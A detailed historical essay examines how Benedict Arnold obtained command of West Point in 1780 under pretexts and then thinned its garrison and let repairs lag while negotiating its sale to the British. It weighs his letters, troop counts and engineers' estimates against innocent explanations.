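# Benedict Arnold at West Point, 1780: a betrayal carried out through ordinary command decisions

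## West Point, Benedict Arnold and how he obtained the command

Benedict Arnold (1741–1801) was a major general in the Continental Army, the regular army of the American states in their war of independence from Britain. In August and September 1780 he commanded West Point, the fortress that closed the Hudson River to British ships, while arranging to surrender it to the British for money. The plan failed when three American militiamen stopped his British contact, Major John André, on 23 September and found papers about the fortress on him. Two days later Arnold escaped to a British warship. Americans still use his name to mean a traitor.

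Most of what people at West Point saw Arnold do was routine. He sent men out to cut firewood, complained of shortages and gathered intelligence about the enemy. He gave nearly every order under a pretext, a reason that would have been acceptable from an honest officer but hid his real aim. Arnold began using pretexts before he arrived, because he needed one to get the post.

Historians can compare Arnold's stated reasons with his intentions because two sets of letters survive. As commander, he wrote constantly to General George Washington, the American commander-in-chief, and to other officers, and those letters stayed in American hands. His secret letters to André went into the papers of General Sir Henry Clinton, the British commander-in-chief in North America, and stayed there for well over a century. According to The Quarto's *Arnold and André* (2015), six trunks of Clinton's papers reached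 the Michigan collector William L. Clements in January 1927, and Clements did not know they contained the details of Arnold's dealings. Van Doren (1941) printed the correspondence in an appendix to *Secret history of the American revolution*.

Neither what Arnold wrote to Washington nor what he wrote to the British can simply be trusted. He had every reason to mislead Washington. Because he was selling the fortress to the British, he may have exaggerated to them how weak it was and how much of that weakness he had arranged. The evidence is most reliable when a decision appears in both sets of letters, or when a third person, such as an engineer or a storekeeper, recorded the same facts for his own purposes.

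### The river and the fortress

The British navy controlled the coast, so men, food and letters passing between New England and the states further south had to go overland and cross the Hudson. If the British held the river, they could cut New England off. The Hudson was also the southern third of a water route through Lake George and Lake Champlain to Canada that either side could use to send an army. *An Infinitely Important Object* (Hollon, 2022), a dissertation on the fortification of the river around West Point, points out that Congress wanted forts there before it had an army to put in them.

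The place to fortify the Hudson was the Highlands, where hills narrow the river about 50 miles north of New York City. At West Point the river makes a double bend. A ship coming up from New York had to turn sharply left, sail about half a mile across the valley, and then turn sharply again to continue north. A wind that suited one leg was wrong for the next, and in the gorge it gusted from all sides. The Hudson is also tidal, so the current runs against a ship for part of every day. Captains kept close under the high ground at the bend and sailing ships rounded it slowly, so gunners on the bank had a large target at short range.

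To stop enemy ships within range of their guns, the Americans floated an iron chain on logs across the river from West Point to Constitution Island. An enemy with enough time could cut the chain, so guns had to cover it and troops had to protect the guns. The Americans had learned this from the loss of two forts beside an earlier barrier five miles downstream. In October 1777, British troops came over the undefended high ground to the west and took both forts in little more than three hours.

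Tadeusz Kościuszko, the Polish colonel and engineer who did most to shape West Point, therefore built in layers. Batteries on the shore covered the chain, and larger forts stood behind them. On the surrounding hills he placed redoubts, small enclosed forts that protect a larger fort or a piece of high ground. Together these defences are usually called "the works". The main fort on the river was named Fort Arnold, after the hero of the Saratoga campaign. The design depended on having men in the redoubts, without whom an attacker could repeat what the British had done in 1777.

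The British never attacked West Point. Hollon credits the layered defences with deterring them, and counts Arnold's treason as their most serious attempt to take it. In April 1781 Clinton was still writing to London that he meant to capture West Point, by a regular attack if necessary.

West Point mattered even more than usual in the summer of 1780. A French army had just landed in Rhode Island, and Washington hoped to join it in an attack on New York City. According to the Clements Library's *Selling West Point*, if the fortress had fallen during that attack, Washington would have had to retreat and leave the French exposed on Long Island, where Clinton could have beaten them separately.

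The same planned attack determined which troops would defend West Point. Continentals were regular soldiers who had enlisted in Congress's army for long terms and had drilled together. Militia were part-time soldiers whom a state called up for a short term. A general about to assault a city wants the regulars with him and leaves militia to hold the fortifications. Washington ordered most of the garrison into the field at the end of July, before Arnold took command.

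### Arnold's record and his grievances

Arnold came from Norwich, Connecticut. He trained as an apothecary, went into trade, and owned three ships by age 26. In May 1775 he shared command, on very bad terms, of the force that seized Fort Ticonderoga on Lake Champlain. That autumn he led an expedition through the Maine wilderness to attack Quebec. American Heritage's *Why Benedict Arnold Did It* (2026) puts the march at 51 days and the losses from death and desertion at 40 per cent. The assault on the city came in a blizzard on the last night of the year. It failed, and a bullet struck Arnold in the leg.

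The next year he built a fleet on Lake Champlain, more or less from standing timber, to block a British invasion from Canada. On 11 October 1776 he fought a stronger British squadron off Valcour Island with fifteen vessels, and within three days he had lost most of them. But winter was close, so the British returned to Canada and postponed the invasion until 1777. The naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, quoted in The Quarto, thought this year's delay made the American victory at Saratoga possible.

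Arnold thought Congress rewarded his service poorly. In February 1777 it promoted five officers junior to him to major general but did not promote him. He resigned, but still fought when the British raided Danbury, Connecticut. Congress then promoted him, but kept him below men he had once outranked. At Saratoga he quarrelled with his commander, Horatio Gates, who took his troops away from him. Arnold still rode into the final battle on 7 October 1777 and led the charge that broke the British line, but Gates hardly mentioned him in his report. A second wound crippled Arnold's leg. Hollon says it was the left leg, which was afterwards two inches shorter than the other, while American Heritage says it was the right.

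One of these grievances was remedied in January 1778, when Washington sent Arnold a new commission and told him that he was "restored to the rank you claim in the line of the Army" (*George Washington to Benedict Arnold, 20 January 1778*).

Since Arnold could not yet ride, Washington made him military commander of Philadelphia when the British left the city in June 1778. He closed the shops while the army took what it needed, lived lavishly, and kept company with families whom the city's revolutionaries suspected of being Loyalists, Americans who sided with the Crown. In April 1779 he married Peggy Shippen, who was 19 and came from one of these families. By Hollon's account, Arnold had spent most of his fortune on the troops he had led. He set about rebuilding it through private trade deals that his office made possible.

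Pennsylvania's governing council brought eight charges against Arnold in February 1779. The court-martial, led by Major General Robert Howe, sat the following winter and convicted him on two lesser counts, for giving a pass to a merchant ship in which he had an interest and for using army wagons to move private goods. Washington reprimanded him in April 1780, about as mildly as he could. The same month, the Board of Treasury ruled that Arnold, who claimed years of back pay, owed Congress money. American Heritage adds that documents found long afterwards showed he had been much more dishonest in Philadelphia than his accusers suspected.

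The National Archives, in its note to *Letter from George Washington to John Jay Regarding Benedict Arnold's Court Martial*, says that bitterness at a false accusation helped lead Arnold to treason. The accusation may have contributed, but the verdict, the reprimand and the Treasury's ruling cannot have prompted his first approach to the British, in May 1779, because they came months later. By then he had already been slighted over promotion and charged by Pennsylvania, and he had an expensive household and a new wife with British friends. The humiliations of early 1780 can explain why he went back to the British that spring.

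While the case dragged on, Arnold professed loyalty to the American cause and secretly dealt with the British. On 5 May 1779 he wrote to Washington demanding an immediate trial and describing himself as "a cripple in the service of my country". Within days his messenger was in New York offering Arnold's services to Clinton. At the court-martial, after months of passing intelligence to the enemy, Arnold told the officers trying him that he had been among the first in the field and had never abandoned his country's service.

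### The secret negotiations

The messenger was Joseph Stansbury, a Loyalist shopkeeper in Philadelphia. He met André in New York at the house of another Loyalist, Jonathan Odell. André was then a young officer on Clinton's staff and handled its secret correspondence. He wrote out his terms on 10 May 1779 and gave Arnold the code name "Monk", after the general who had turned against Parliament and restored the English monarchy in 1660. According to the Clements Library's *Terms of Betrayal*, André asked for troop numbers, positions and movements, and promised a larger reward for helping the British defeat an American force or for handing one over.

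Both sides were to use a book code. Each kept a copy of the same book, at first Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, and replaced each word they wanted to hide with three numbers giving its page, line and position in the line. André also suggested invisible ink and hinted that letters between ladies might carry hidden writing between the lines. How much Peggy Arnold knew is still disputed. In August 1780 Odell was forwarding to André extracts from letters Arnold had addressed to her as Mrs Moore, so she was at least a channel for the correspondence.

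The British always wanted Arnold to betray a command more than they wanted information. Mark (2014), in *For Sale*, uses Van Doren's texts to show that André proposed in 1779 that Arnold take a command and let himself be "surprized or cut off". If 5,000 or 6,000 men were lost, the British would pay "twice as many thousand Guineas", or about two guineas a man (a guinea was slightly more than a pound). André first raised West Point at the end of July, after the Americans had stormed the British post at Stony Point on the lower Hudson. Arnold wanted a promise of money whatever happened, and the talks lapsed in August.

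Arnold reopened his negotiations with the British in the spring of 1780 with more valuable intelligence. Washington trusted him and talked freely at dinner, and on 7 June Arnold wrote to British headquarters that a French fleet and army were on their way. Washington had also given him a proclamation to get printed, addressed to the people of Canada and announcing an invasion. It was meant to mislead Clinton about where the attack would come. Arnold sent one copy to the printer and another to Stansbury, as the Clements Library's *Military Secrets* recounts.

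In mid-June, Arnold stopped to inspect West Point on his way to Connecticut. He reported to the British on the garrison, the layout and the state of the works, calling some parts neglected and others "wretchedly planned". The army's own engineers supported his criticism two weeks later, when they sent in a long list of repairs. Arnold also told André that he expected to have the command soon.

On 12 July, in the letter now catalogued as *Benedict Arnold Letter to John André, July 12, 1780*, Arnold explained that he wanted the command of West Point because it was a post in which he could render "the most essential Services, and which will be in my disposal". He did not yet have the command. Near the top of the letter he writes that he expects to have it soon, but further down he says he has already accepted it.

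Three days later Arnold named his price in *Benedict Arnold Letter to John André, July 15, 1780*, which survives in code and in Odell's decoding. He asked Clinton to guarantee him £10,000 for the property he stood to lose and a lifetime pension, which Hollon gives as £500 a year, to replace his American pay. Separately, he wanted £20,000 if he produced a plan by which Clinton got "West Point, the Garrison, etc.", and called this "a cheap purchase for an object of so much importance". He also insisted on meeting a British officer in person.

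Arnold was selling the garrison along with the fortress. Sending soldiers away would make the fortress easier to take, but if he sent them all away, he would have less to deliver.

André answered on 24 July that Clinton would pay the £20,000 for the fortress and would still reward Arnold if the attempt failed. But he refused to guarantee £10,000 and an annuity "whether Services are performed or not", writing that such a promise "can never be made". Hollon quotes the refusal from Clinton's papers. Arnold could therefore be sure of a fortune only if he delivered the fortress.

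Because the letters travelled slowly, Arnold learned only on 24 August that the British had agreed to his price. Emerging Revolutionary War's *Arnold's Treason* (2020) dates his acceptance of the terms to 30 August. By then he had been in command for more than three weeks, so he had asked for West Point, obtained it and begun to run it without knowing whether the British would pay what he wanted.

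### The campaign for the command

Arnold wanted West Point because he could sell it to the British. He could not tell Washington this, so he let other people ask for him, and they did not know his purpose. Philip Schuyler, a New York general and landowner who was friendly with Peggy Arnold, raised the matter with Washington in May. Robert R. Livingston, a New York politician who had helped draft the Declaration of Independence, wrote to Washington on 22 June.

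Livingston and Schuyler had a good case for giving Arnold the command. The officer in command at West Point was Robert Howe, who had presided over Arnold's court-martial. Howe's record in the south was poor, he had botched a recent attack on the lower Hudson, and part of his garrison had mutinied in May. Livingston told Washington that Howe had had "no opportunity of acquiring a military character", and doubted that militia would stand firm under him. Schuyler said that New York wanted the hero of Saratoga. The state also had reason to fear an attack. The Americans had just lost Charleston, with about 5,000 men, and on 25 June Washington wrote to Congress that he could explain the enemy's latest movements only as the start of an attempt on West Point.

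Howe's position was also awkward for Washington, who could not dismiss a gentleman of that rank without disgracing him and had instead been supporting him with capable subordinates. Arnold was more senior and more popular, and his injury suited him to a fixed post, so appointing him would have been a convenient way to replace Howe.

Even so, Washington wanted Arnold in the field. According to the Clements Library, Washington agreed in his 29 June reply to Livingston that Arnold should have West Point, but Mark reads the same reply as postponing the decision. Mark's reading better fits what happened on 31 July, when Arnold met Washington as the army was crossing the Hudson at King's Ferry and Washington offered him command of the left wing in the coming attack on New York.

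The field command was an honour, and about the best chance Arnold could have hoped for to make up for his recent reprimand. But it threatened his plan to sell West Point to the British. He had quoted them a price two weeks earlier, before he commanded the fortress, and now he looked unlikely ever to command it. He told Washington that his leg would not let him serve in the field. Washington was "perplexed", as American Heritage puts it, because no general in the army had been harder to keep out of a fight. He gave way, and Arnold had command of West Point on 3 August.

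Arnold's bad leg was a very good pretext for requesting West Point because the injury was real. He had been wounded in the service and limped visibly, and no polite officer would have asked him to prove that he was in pain. An honest general in his condition could have requested the post for the same reason, and some would have. Arnold had not always sought a command in the Highlands. As late as May he had asked for a naval command in the Caribbean, which also made sense for a man who found it hard to ride a horse.

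Arnold's later service casts doubt on his claim that his injured leg made him unfit for field command. The Quarto records that by the last months of 1780, now a British brigadier, he was pressing Clinton for a command in the field. That winter he took about 1,600 men to Virginia and sacked Richmond. His leg had had a little longer to heal, and much of that campaign went by water, but since he could lead raids in January, he could probably have commanded a wing of the army the previous August.

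Nobody could have known that at the time. Washington saw a brave officer turning down the kind of service he was famous for and asking for a quiet post instead. The request was strange, but Arnold's injured leg, which forced him to lean on a cane, seemed to explain it.

### Washington's instructions of 3 August

Washington's order appointing Arnold set out what he expected of the commander at West Point. Emerging Revolutionary War prints it in full. Because Washington wrote it before anyone had suspicions, it is the fairest standard for judging what Arnold did next. Its points, in modern words, were these:

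- Take command of West Point and its dependencies, from Fishkill in the north to King's Ferry in the south, including the infantry and cavalry posted towards the British lines on the east side of the river.
- Try to obtain "every intelligence of the Enemy's motions".
- Hold West Point with militia from New Hampshire and Massachusetts. Once 1,200 of them have arrived, send the New York militia to the main army; once Massachusetts alone has supplied 1,500, send on the New Hampshire men as well.
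- Keep Colonel James Livingston's regiment in the redoubts at Stony Point and Verplanck's Point, which guard King's Ferry.
- Bring the militia down from their assembly point at Claverack as fast as they come in, and see that there is food for them there.
- Have the garrison carry on the works "as expeditiously as possible", under the direction of the engineers.
- Preserve the stores with care, and have the provisions inspected often, the salted meat above all.
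- Keep a supply of food inside each separate work in case of sudden attack, and build weatherproof storage in the smaller works that have none.
- Send an accurate return of the militia as soon as possible, and report regularly as the number grows. (A return is a written report of numbers, whether of men fit for duty or of stores in hand.)
- Forward any recruits meant for the Continental regiments.
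- Watch the daily issue of rations and check it against the returns, so that nobody draws more than his due.

Washington could check some of these points from a distance. He could see whether a return had arrived and compare it with the one before. He had to leave other points to the commander's judgment. "As expeditiously as possible" set no deadline, and a commander with too few carpenters could miss any deadline in good faith. The order to gather intelligence was the most useful to Arnold because it gave him a standing reason to deal with people who crossed the enemy's lines.

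Washington had also assigned the repairs to the garrison. The militiamen who were supposed to man the redoubts had to rebuild them too, and the post's firewood, boats and guard duties also required men. Every man Arnold sent elsewhere, even for a good reason, left fewer for both the defence and the repairs. Arnold set up his headquarters on 5 August in a house across the river, about two miles below the fortress, and began issuing orders.

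## Sending the garrison away on ordinary duties

Washington sent most of West Point's soldiers away about a week before Arnold took command, and Arnold had no part in the decision. In mid-June, expecting the British to attack the fortress, Washington had put five brigades there under Major General Alexander McDougall. On 27 July, according to Hollon, he ordered Robert Howe to keep one New Hampshire brigade and some militia and send everyone else to Fishkill to gather for the attack on New York City.

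The French were one reason for haste. *George Washington to Chevalier de la Luzerne, 27 July 1780*, written the same day, reported rumours to the French minister that the British meant to attack the French fleet and army. If the Americans threatened New York, Clinton would have to consider keeping his troops there. Washington therefore deliberately reduced the garrison of his most important fortress because he thought he needed the men more elsewhere.

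The soldiers who left were also the better trained. Baron von Steuben, the Prussian officer who oversaw the army's drill, had spent about a month at West Point exercising the garrison daily and planning a light infantry force for the coming campaign. To make time for drill, he suspended fatigue duty (labour such as digging and carrying), which delayed the repairs. Steuben was loyal and very able, and Washington shared his purpose. Anyone who had served at West Point that summer had therefore already seen a good officer take men off the works, as Arnold was about to do.

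Arnold reported to the British that the departure of the Continentals had left 1,500 Massachusetts militia, who were "in want of tents, provisions and almost everything". Encyclopedia.com's article *Arnold's Treason* dates his report to 5 August, the day he set up his headquarters, but Hollon puts a report with the same figure at the end of the month. If the earlier date is right, 1,500 is roughly the strength he inherited, because he had not yet had time to send anyone away.

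Washington seems to have thought that about 1,500 militia could hold West Point. His instructions of 3 August told Arnold to release the New Hampshire men once Massachusetts alone had supplied that number. He must have expected some of the militia to be away cutting wood or rowing boats. But he also wanted them to repair the works, and on 1 July the engineers had asked for 800 labourers, besides carpenters and masons. That work could have occupied half the militia even if every man had been present.

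### Firewood and the guards at Fishkill

In August Arnold sent 200 men from West Point to cut firewood under Colonel Udny Hay, who commanded at Fishkill, just under ten miles to the north. The garrison orders that Hollon cites for this period are dated 16 August, so Arnold probably sent the men within two weeks of his arrival.

The garrison did need wood. In November 1779 McDougall had warned Washington that West Point had to lay in supplies before the cold came, but the army failed to do so. A blizzard in early January dropped several feet of snow on the Highlands. The garrison had so little wood that even men with huts stayed in bed to keep warm. Others were trapped in their tents until the storm ended. Major General William Heath, then in command, told the governor of New York that the post was dangerously short of food and fuel. His men were dragging supplies in by hand because the horses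 had no forage.

Before the winter was over, the soldiers had torn timber out of several of the fortifications and burned it. A commander who wanted to preserve them therefore had reason to stock up on firewood. August was a sensible time to begin because the roads were dry and the wood would have some months to season before it was needed. If Arnold had been loyal, he would probably have sent out woodcutters too, to avoid a second winter like the last.

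Colonel John Lamb objected. Arnold lived across the river from West Point, but Lamb commanded the garrison there and would have to find men for the redoubts if the British came. According to Encyclopedia.com, Lamb was particularly bothered that he had already sent Hay 200 militia for guard duty. The woodcutters brought the total to 400. If the garrison was still about 1,500 strong, Hay would have more than a quarter of it.

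Arnold overruled Lamb and sent the woodcutters anyway. Some accounts give their number as 500 instead of 200. The figure of 200 is more useful because it comes with the name of the officer who received the men and Lamb's reason for objecting. Arnold's own count in September doesn't show which number is right, because it included everyone away from the post on such duties and the total is large enough for either.

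The guards at Fishkill are easier to explain than the woodcutters. The army kept stores there that needed guarding, and the work suited militia because standing sentry took less training than fighting in the field. Lamb had sent these 200 men himself, before the dispute about firewood. An honest commander would have left some guards at Fishkill, though he might have asked whether Hay needed so many.

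Overruling Lamb was not suspicious in itself. Arnold's district ran from Fishkill to King's Ferry, and a commander with several posts to supply will often disappoint the colonel at one of them. Lamb naturally put West Point first. But he had raised a specific problem, and Arnold had several fairly easy ways to solve it. He could have told Hay to set some of the 200 guards to cutting wood, sent the woodcutters in smaller parties, had them work close enough to the fortress to hear the alarm guns, or waited until more militia came in.

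Arnold could also have taken the problem to Washington. West Point did not have enough men to guard Fishkill, cut a winter's wood and rebuild the redoubts at once, and only Washington could send more or say which job should wait. Major General Nathanael Greene, who took over the post in October, did complain to Washington that he had too few men both to stand guard and to rebuild.

An honest but stubborn commander might also have ignored Lamb. Arnold had quarrelled with colleagues throughout the war, so nobody who knew him would have been surprised to see him brush off a colonel. His answer to Lamb suggests treason only when read alongside his secret letters, which show that a small garrison was useful to him. Lamb could see the garrison shrinking but had no access to the letters.

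### The boats and the lines

Crewing boats occupied another large share of the men. West Point stood on one bank of the river, Arnold's headquarters and several of the defences stood on the other, and much of the food and building material came by water. The army used flat-bottomed boats called batteaux. In September Arnold counted 166 militiamen serving as boatmen at Stony Point and Verplanck's Point, the two ends of King's Ferry. He also listed 250 boatmen and artificers (craftsmen such as carpenters and smiths) without saying where they were.

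Washington's army had used the crossing at King's Ferry at the end of July, and Washington had ordered Arnold to hold the forts on either side of it. Any commander would have kept crews there, but men rowing boats some ten miles downstream could not defend the hills behind West Point. Militia on boat duty still counted towards their brigade's strength, so anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the garrison larger than it was.

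Arnold also had troops "on the lines", the country east of the Hudson that faced the British outposts. Three regiments of Connecticut militia under Colonel Wells were near North Castle, about ten miles east of Verplanck's Point. A party of New York levies, short-term troops raised by the state, was with them, along with Colonel Sheldon's dragoons, about half of whom had horses. Their job was to watch the roads from New York and warn of an attack.

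Arnold inherited these soldiers with the command, as Washington's instructions had put the infantry and cavalry on that side of the river under him. Without them, the garrison at West Point could have learned of a British advance by land only when the British were very close. An honest commander would have kept them where they were and might have asked for more horses.

### Where the men would go in an alarm

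A garrison too small to man all its works has to decide in advance which posts to fill first. It does this in its alarm orders, which assign each company a place to go when the guns signal an attack. Hollon writes that Arnold rearranged these orders so that critical posts would be short of men. Hollon does not name the posts, but the surviving part of the artillery's orders indicates some of them.

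*Artillery Orders found on Major John André, 1780*, from the New York State Archives, dates the orders 5 September and names Major Sebastian Bauman, who commanded the artillery at West Point, as the signer. In the text reproduced by croton.news, Bauman sends one company, under a lieutenant, to the South Battery. The Chain Battery, Sherburne's Redoubt and the brass field pieces, which were light, movable guns, get no company of their own, and the men at Fort Arnold were to man them "as Occation may require". Bauman also ordered the artificers to go to Fort Arnold and wait for instructions.

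The Chain Battery is the most worrying of these, because under these orders the guns that protected the chain would have no crew until someone at Fort Arnold decided to send one. If a British ship came up with a good wind, the gunners might have very little time. Whoever decided when the "occasion" had come would in practice control whether the guns fired at all, and Arnold outranked everyone there.

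But the orders also make sense without treachery. Lamb's regiment, which supplied the gunners, had 167 men in September for all the batteries and forts. With so few, an artillery officer could either spread them thinly over every gun or keep a reserve in the main fort and send it where the attack came. The second choice is reasonable when nobody knows whether the enemy will come by river or over the hills. Nothing suggests that Bauman knew of the plot. On 13 August he had complained to Alexander Hamilton, Washington's aide, that constant changes of commander were damaging discipline and delaying the works. An officer trying to weaken the post would hardly have drawn headquarters' attention to its problems.

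It is hard to tell how much of the order was Arnold's idea, but he put a copy among the papers he gave André on 22 September. According to the New York State Archives' *Papers Found on British Spy Major Andre ("Andre Papers")*, the collection includes the disposition of both troops and artillery in case of alarm. The order was defensible as a way of saving gunners, but it became much more dangerous once the enemy knew which guns would have no crews at the start of an attack.

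### Arnold's count of 13 September

The same bundle contained a count of Arnold's forces in his own handwriting, dated 13 September, two days after a first attempt to meet André had failed. The NYS Archives Partnership Trust's *Estimate of Forces at West Point, 1780* prints a transcription. Arnold used the army's phrase "on command" for soldiers sent away from their post on a particular duty.

| Troops | Men |
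|---|---|
| Massachusetts militia brigade and two New Hampshire regiments, including 166 boatmen at King's Ferry | 992 |
| Militia "on command" and on extra duties at Fishkill, New Windsor and elsewhere | 852 |
| Connecticut militia near North Castle | 488 |
| New York levies on the lines | 115 |
| Lamb's regiment | 167 |
| Livingston's regiment at Verplanck's Point and Stony Point | 80 |
| Sheldon's dragoons on the lines | 142 |
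| Boatmen and artificers | 250 |
| **Total** | **3,086** |

The transcription gives 458 for the Connecticut militia, which is probably a misreading of 488. Arnold's militia subtotal of 2,447 is 30 more than the printed figures add up to, and it agrees with his grand total of 3,086.

The top two figures add up to 1,844 militiamen, of whom 852, or 46 per cent, were away on command. The 992 who remained with their units included the 166 boatmen at King's Ferry, so only 826 were left for West Point. More of the militia were on duty at Fishkill, New Windsor and similar places than at the fortress they had come to defend.

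Lamb had complained about the loss of 400 men, the woodcutters and the Fishkill guards. Unless those parties had grown, the other 452 of the 852 men away by the middle of September were on other errands. Arnold gives no breakdown, so the errands can't be judged one by one. New Windsor is on the Hudson about five miles above West Point, and men there and at Fishkill could have been guarding supplies, moving them or helping with the wood.

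If Arnold's August figure was accurate, the militia had grown from 1,500 to 1,844 since he arrived. In the same weeks, the number of men at West Point fell to little more than half of what Washington had seemed willing to accept. Some of the difference would have arisen under any commander. Still, a commander ought to have noticed that his main post had fewer men even though he had received more, and Arnold plainly did, because he wrote the figures down for the enemy.

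Another paper in the bundle, the New York State Archives' *A list of the number of men necessary for West Point*, identifies its author as Villefranche, an engineer at the post. His total is usually given as about 2,400 men. The figure is valuable because Villefranche, not Arnold, worked out what the walls and redoubts required. An honest commander would have wanted the same list to plan his defence.

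Of the 2,400 men required, Arnold had 993, or about 41 per cent, made up of the 826 militiamen and Lamb's 167 artillerymen. If all 250 boatmen and artificers were at West Point and manned the works, the total would be 1,243, or about 52 per cent. The best estimate is between the two, since Bauman's orders brought the artificers into Fort Arnold in an alarm.

Bringing back the 852 detached men would have raised the garrison from about half of the requirement to roughly 77 to 87 per cent, or between 1,845 and 2,095 men. West Point would still have been short because Washington had taken troops in July, and the militia were not as good as the Continentals who had left. But the outer redoubts would have had something close to a proper guard.

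Arnold had reasons to shade these figures. He wanted the British to believe that the fortress would fall easily, which called for a small garrison, but he also wanted them to feel that they were getting their money's worth. According to Encyclopedia.com, Clinton was to pay £20,000 for the fortress with its artillery, its stores and a garrison of 3,000 men. Arnold reached 3,086 by counting the dragoons and the militia near North Castle, who could not surrender with West Point. That may be a coincidence, since the paper covers West Point "and its dependences" and those troops were under his command. Still, the figures suited him, because the total met the terms of the bargain and the breakdown suggested that the British would face little resistance.

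Since Arnold was selling the garrison as well as the fortress, he may have deliberately left it thin but not empty. A nearly deserted fortress would also have alarmed his officers, but they had seen a garrison short of men before. During the previous winter, illness, leave and discharge had cut the number of fit soldiers in the Highlands by almost half. Washington himself was sending militia home in the late summer of 1780. *The Papers of George Washington* (University of Virginia Press) connects this with the need to save supplies after bad news from the French and from the army in the south.

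Arnold warned the British in a note beside the figure of 852 that these men "may be called in". Fishkill and New Windsor were close enough for many of them to return within a day if a messenger reached them quickly and boats were ready. Sending them out was therefore much less drastic than discharging them. It left the fortress weak only while its commander kept them away or a surprise attack prevented their return.

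An honest commander would have watched for signs that it was time to recall the detached men, and Arnold described one in a letter to a supplier on 4 September (*Benedict Arnold to Ebenezer Foote regarding goods*). He wrote that the British seemed to be preparing some important movement and might attack his posts, and he asked Foote to hurry the cattle meant for West Point so that the garrison would have enough food. Nine days later he counted 852 men away from the garrison.

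Hurrying the cattle was correct if Arnold expected an attack, and Washington's instructions about provisions required it. But the food would be of limited use in a siege without soldiers to defend West Point. A loyal officer who believed his own letter to Foote would first have brought in the woodcutters, because the redoubts needed men more urgently and the woodcutting could be put off for a few weeks. He might have left the guards at Fishkill and the crews at King's Ferry, and he would certainly have kept the troops on the lines to warn him.

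An innocent explanation is possible even here. Commanders often exaggerated a threat to get supplies moving, and Arnold may have overstated the danger to Foote. A cautious commander might also have waited for British ships to leave New York before interrupting the work. But by September, Arnold's own written warning to Foote was a better argument for recalling the men than anything Lamb had said about the numbers in August. The woodcutters were still out on 25 September, when Washington called them in.

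## Leaving the forts, the chain and the stores unrepaired

The men Arnold sent to cut wood, stand guard and row boats could have been repairing West Point. Five weeks before he arrived, the engineers had reported that the fortifications needed more than a thousand workers. The damage they described dated back to the previous autumn.

### The winter of 1779–80

In the autumn of 1779 Washington hoped to attack New York City with the help of a French fleet. He stopped construction at West Point so the workmen could make thousands of fascines, bundles of brushwood used to build siege works. The fleet never came, and Washington gave up the plan on 11 November. According to Hollon, West Point had by then gone eight weeks without proper attention.

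Brigadier General Louis Duportail, the army's chief engineer, recommended changes to every structure on both sides of the river. The garrison also had to build or repair the gun platforms at every battery and redoubt. But the soldiers had finished only one of the new barracks when snow began falling at the start of December.

On the evening of 9 January 1780 the North Redoubt, on the east side of the river, caught fire. Soldiers from two brigades fought the blaze until four in the morning to save the powder, ammunition and food inside. The timbers fitted together so tightly that the men could not get at the flames. Less than three weeks later, one of the two barracks on the plain burned down. Washington suspected arson, but Heath, who was in command, found no evidence of it.

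By spring, snow, ice and wind had worn down the stone ramparts and the earth banks that sheltered the defenders, and the fascines had rotted. The garrison had too little lumber to replace the timber it had burned for fuel. The army had no money to buy more, and state law barred it from seizing what it needed. Kościuszko warned that without more men and supplies he could not finish the repairs in time for the summer campaign.

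Robert Howe took command on 21 February and stayed indoors at his headquarters until the weather turned warm several weeks later. His men routinely ignored his orders and he seldom punished them for it, so the repairs went slowly. In early July he sent Washington the engineers' latest estimates and admitted that the works "want a great Deal to be done to them".

### What the engineers asked for on 1 July

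Kościuszko and Lieutenant Colonel Jean-Baptiste Gouvion, a French engineer, had divided the works between them and listed what each part needed.

| | Gouvion | Kościuszko |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Redoubts 1, 2 and 3 | Redoubt 4, Fort Putnam, Fort Arnold, Fort Constitution, Wyllys' Redoubt |
| Labourers | 200 | 600 |
| Carpenters | 40 | 160 |
| Masons | 6 | 20 |
| **Total workers** | **246** | **780** |
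| Teams of horses | 6 | 12 |
| Time | One month | Two months |

Gouvion wanted to complete four batteries and build platforms for eight guns. Kościuszko's list was mostly repairs, with some new construction. He said the repairs would take six months with only the men he had.

Neither engineer calculated how much an honest commander could have repaired in the time Arnold had, but their figures allow an estimate. Employing 780 workers for two months comes to 1,560 worker-months. The same work over six months takes 260 workers, so Kościuszko probably had about that many. Arnold ran the post for 51 days, from 5 August, when he set up his headquarters, to 25 September, when he fled. Six months is about 183 days, so at Kościuszko's rate an honest commander would have finished 51/183 of the programme, or about 28 per cent.

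The calculation assumes that the work went at a steady pace, that materials arrived when the men needed them, and that the 260 workers included enough carpenters and masons. It also assumes that as many workers were available in August as on 1 July, which is probably too generous because most of the garrison left at the end of July. A commander who kept more of the militia at West Point could have found extra labourers, but he could not have trained them as carpenters. With all 780 workers, he would have finished about 84 per cent of the work.

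An honest commander might instead have started with Gouvion's shorter list. If the same 260 men could do that work, they would have finished in about 29 days, leaving three weeks for the most urgent of Kościuszko's repairs. Either way, most of the programme would still have been undone in late September, so the poor condition of the forts is weak evidence of treason. Neglect of repairs that were urgent, or that Arnold could have made with what he had, would be stronger evidence.

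### Arnold's letters about repairs

Kościuszko left West Point the day before Arnold arrived. Hollon names Gouvion as his replacement and says that Gouvion needed time to learn the job. Some delay was natural, but Gouvion already knew the place, having surveyed three of the redoubts a month earlier. The New York State Archives list Villefranche as chief engineer from 1780, and by 21 August he was reporting to Arnold on the chain. Whichever of them was in charge, Arnold could truthfully blame part of the delay on the loss of Kościuszko, who had designed most of the works.

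Arnold also found that essential equipment was missing from the storehouses. Hollon's sources for this part of the story include a letter of 16 August from Arnold to Timothy Pickering, the quartermaster general, whose department was responsible for supplying such equipment.

On 22 August Arnold wrote to George Clinton, the governor of New York, who was on the American side despite sharing a surname with the British commander. In *Letter from Benedict Arnold to George Clinton*, The Henry Ford museum says that Arnold asked for permission to make repairs but really intended to weaken the fort. His secret letters support the claim about his intent. But a loyal commander might have sent the same request, because the army could not legally seize materials in New York and he would have needed the state's help.

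The next day Arnold wrote to Pickering that the chain was sinking. On 25 August he threatened to flog soldiers who burned timber intended for the chain. In ten days he had raised the condition of the post with the quartermaster general, the governor and his own garrison. An officer reading these letters would have thought Arnold was working hard on the repairs, although in most of them he asked someone else to act.

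Some repairs continued under Arnold. When he described Fort Putnam for the British, he wrote that its broken east wall was "rebuilding from the foundation". Stopping all the work would have been hard to explain to his engineers.

### The sinking chain

The chain had given trouble from the beginning. The surviving links average about 105 pounds each, according to Sheffield's *The Chain and Boom*, and they hung from log rafts that slowly soaked up water. The Americans first stretched the chain across the river in April 1778. When they took it out that December, at least half the logs needed replacing, although they had dried and pitched them in the spring.

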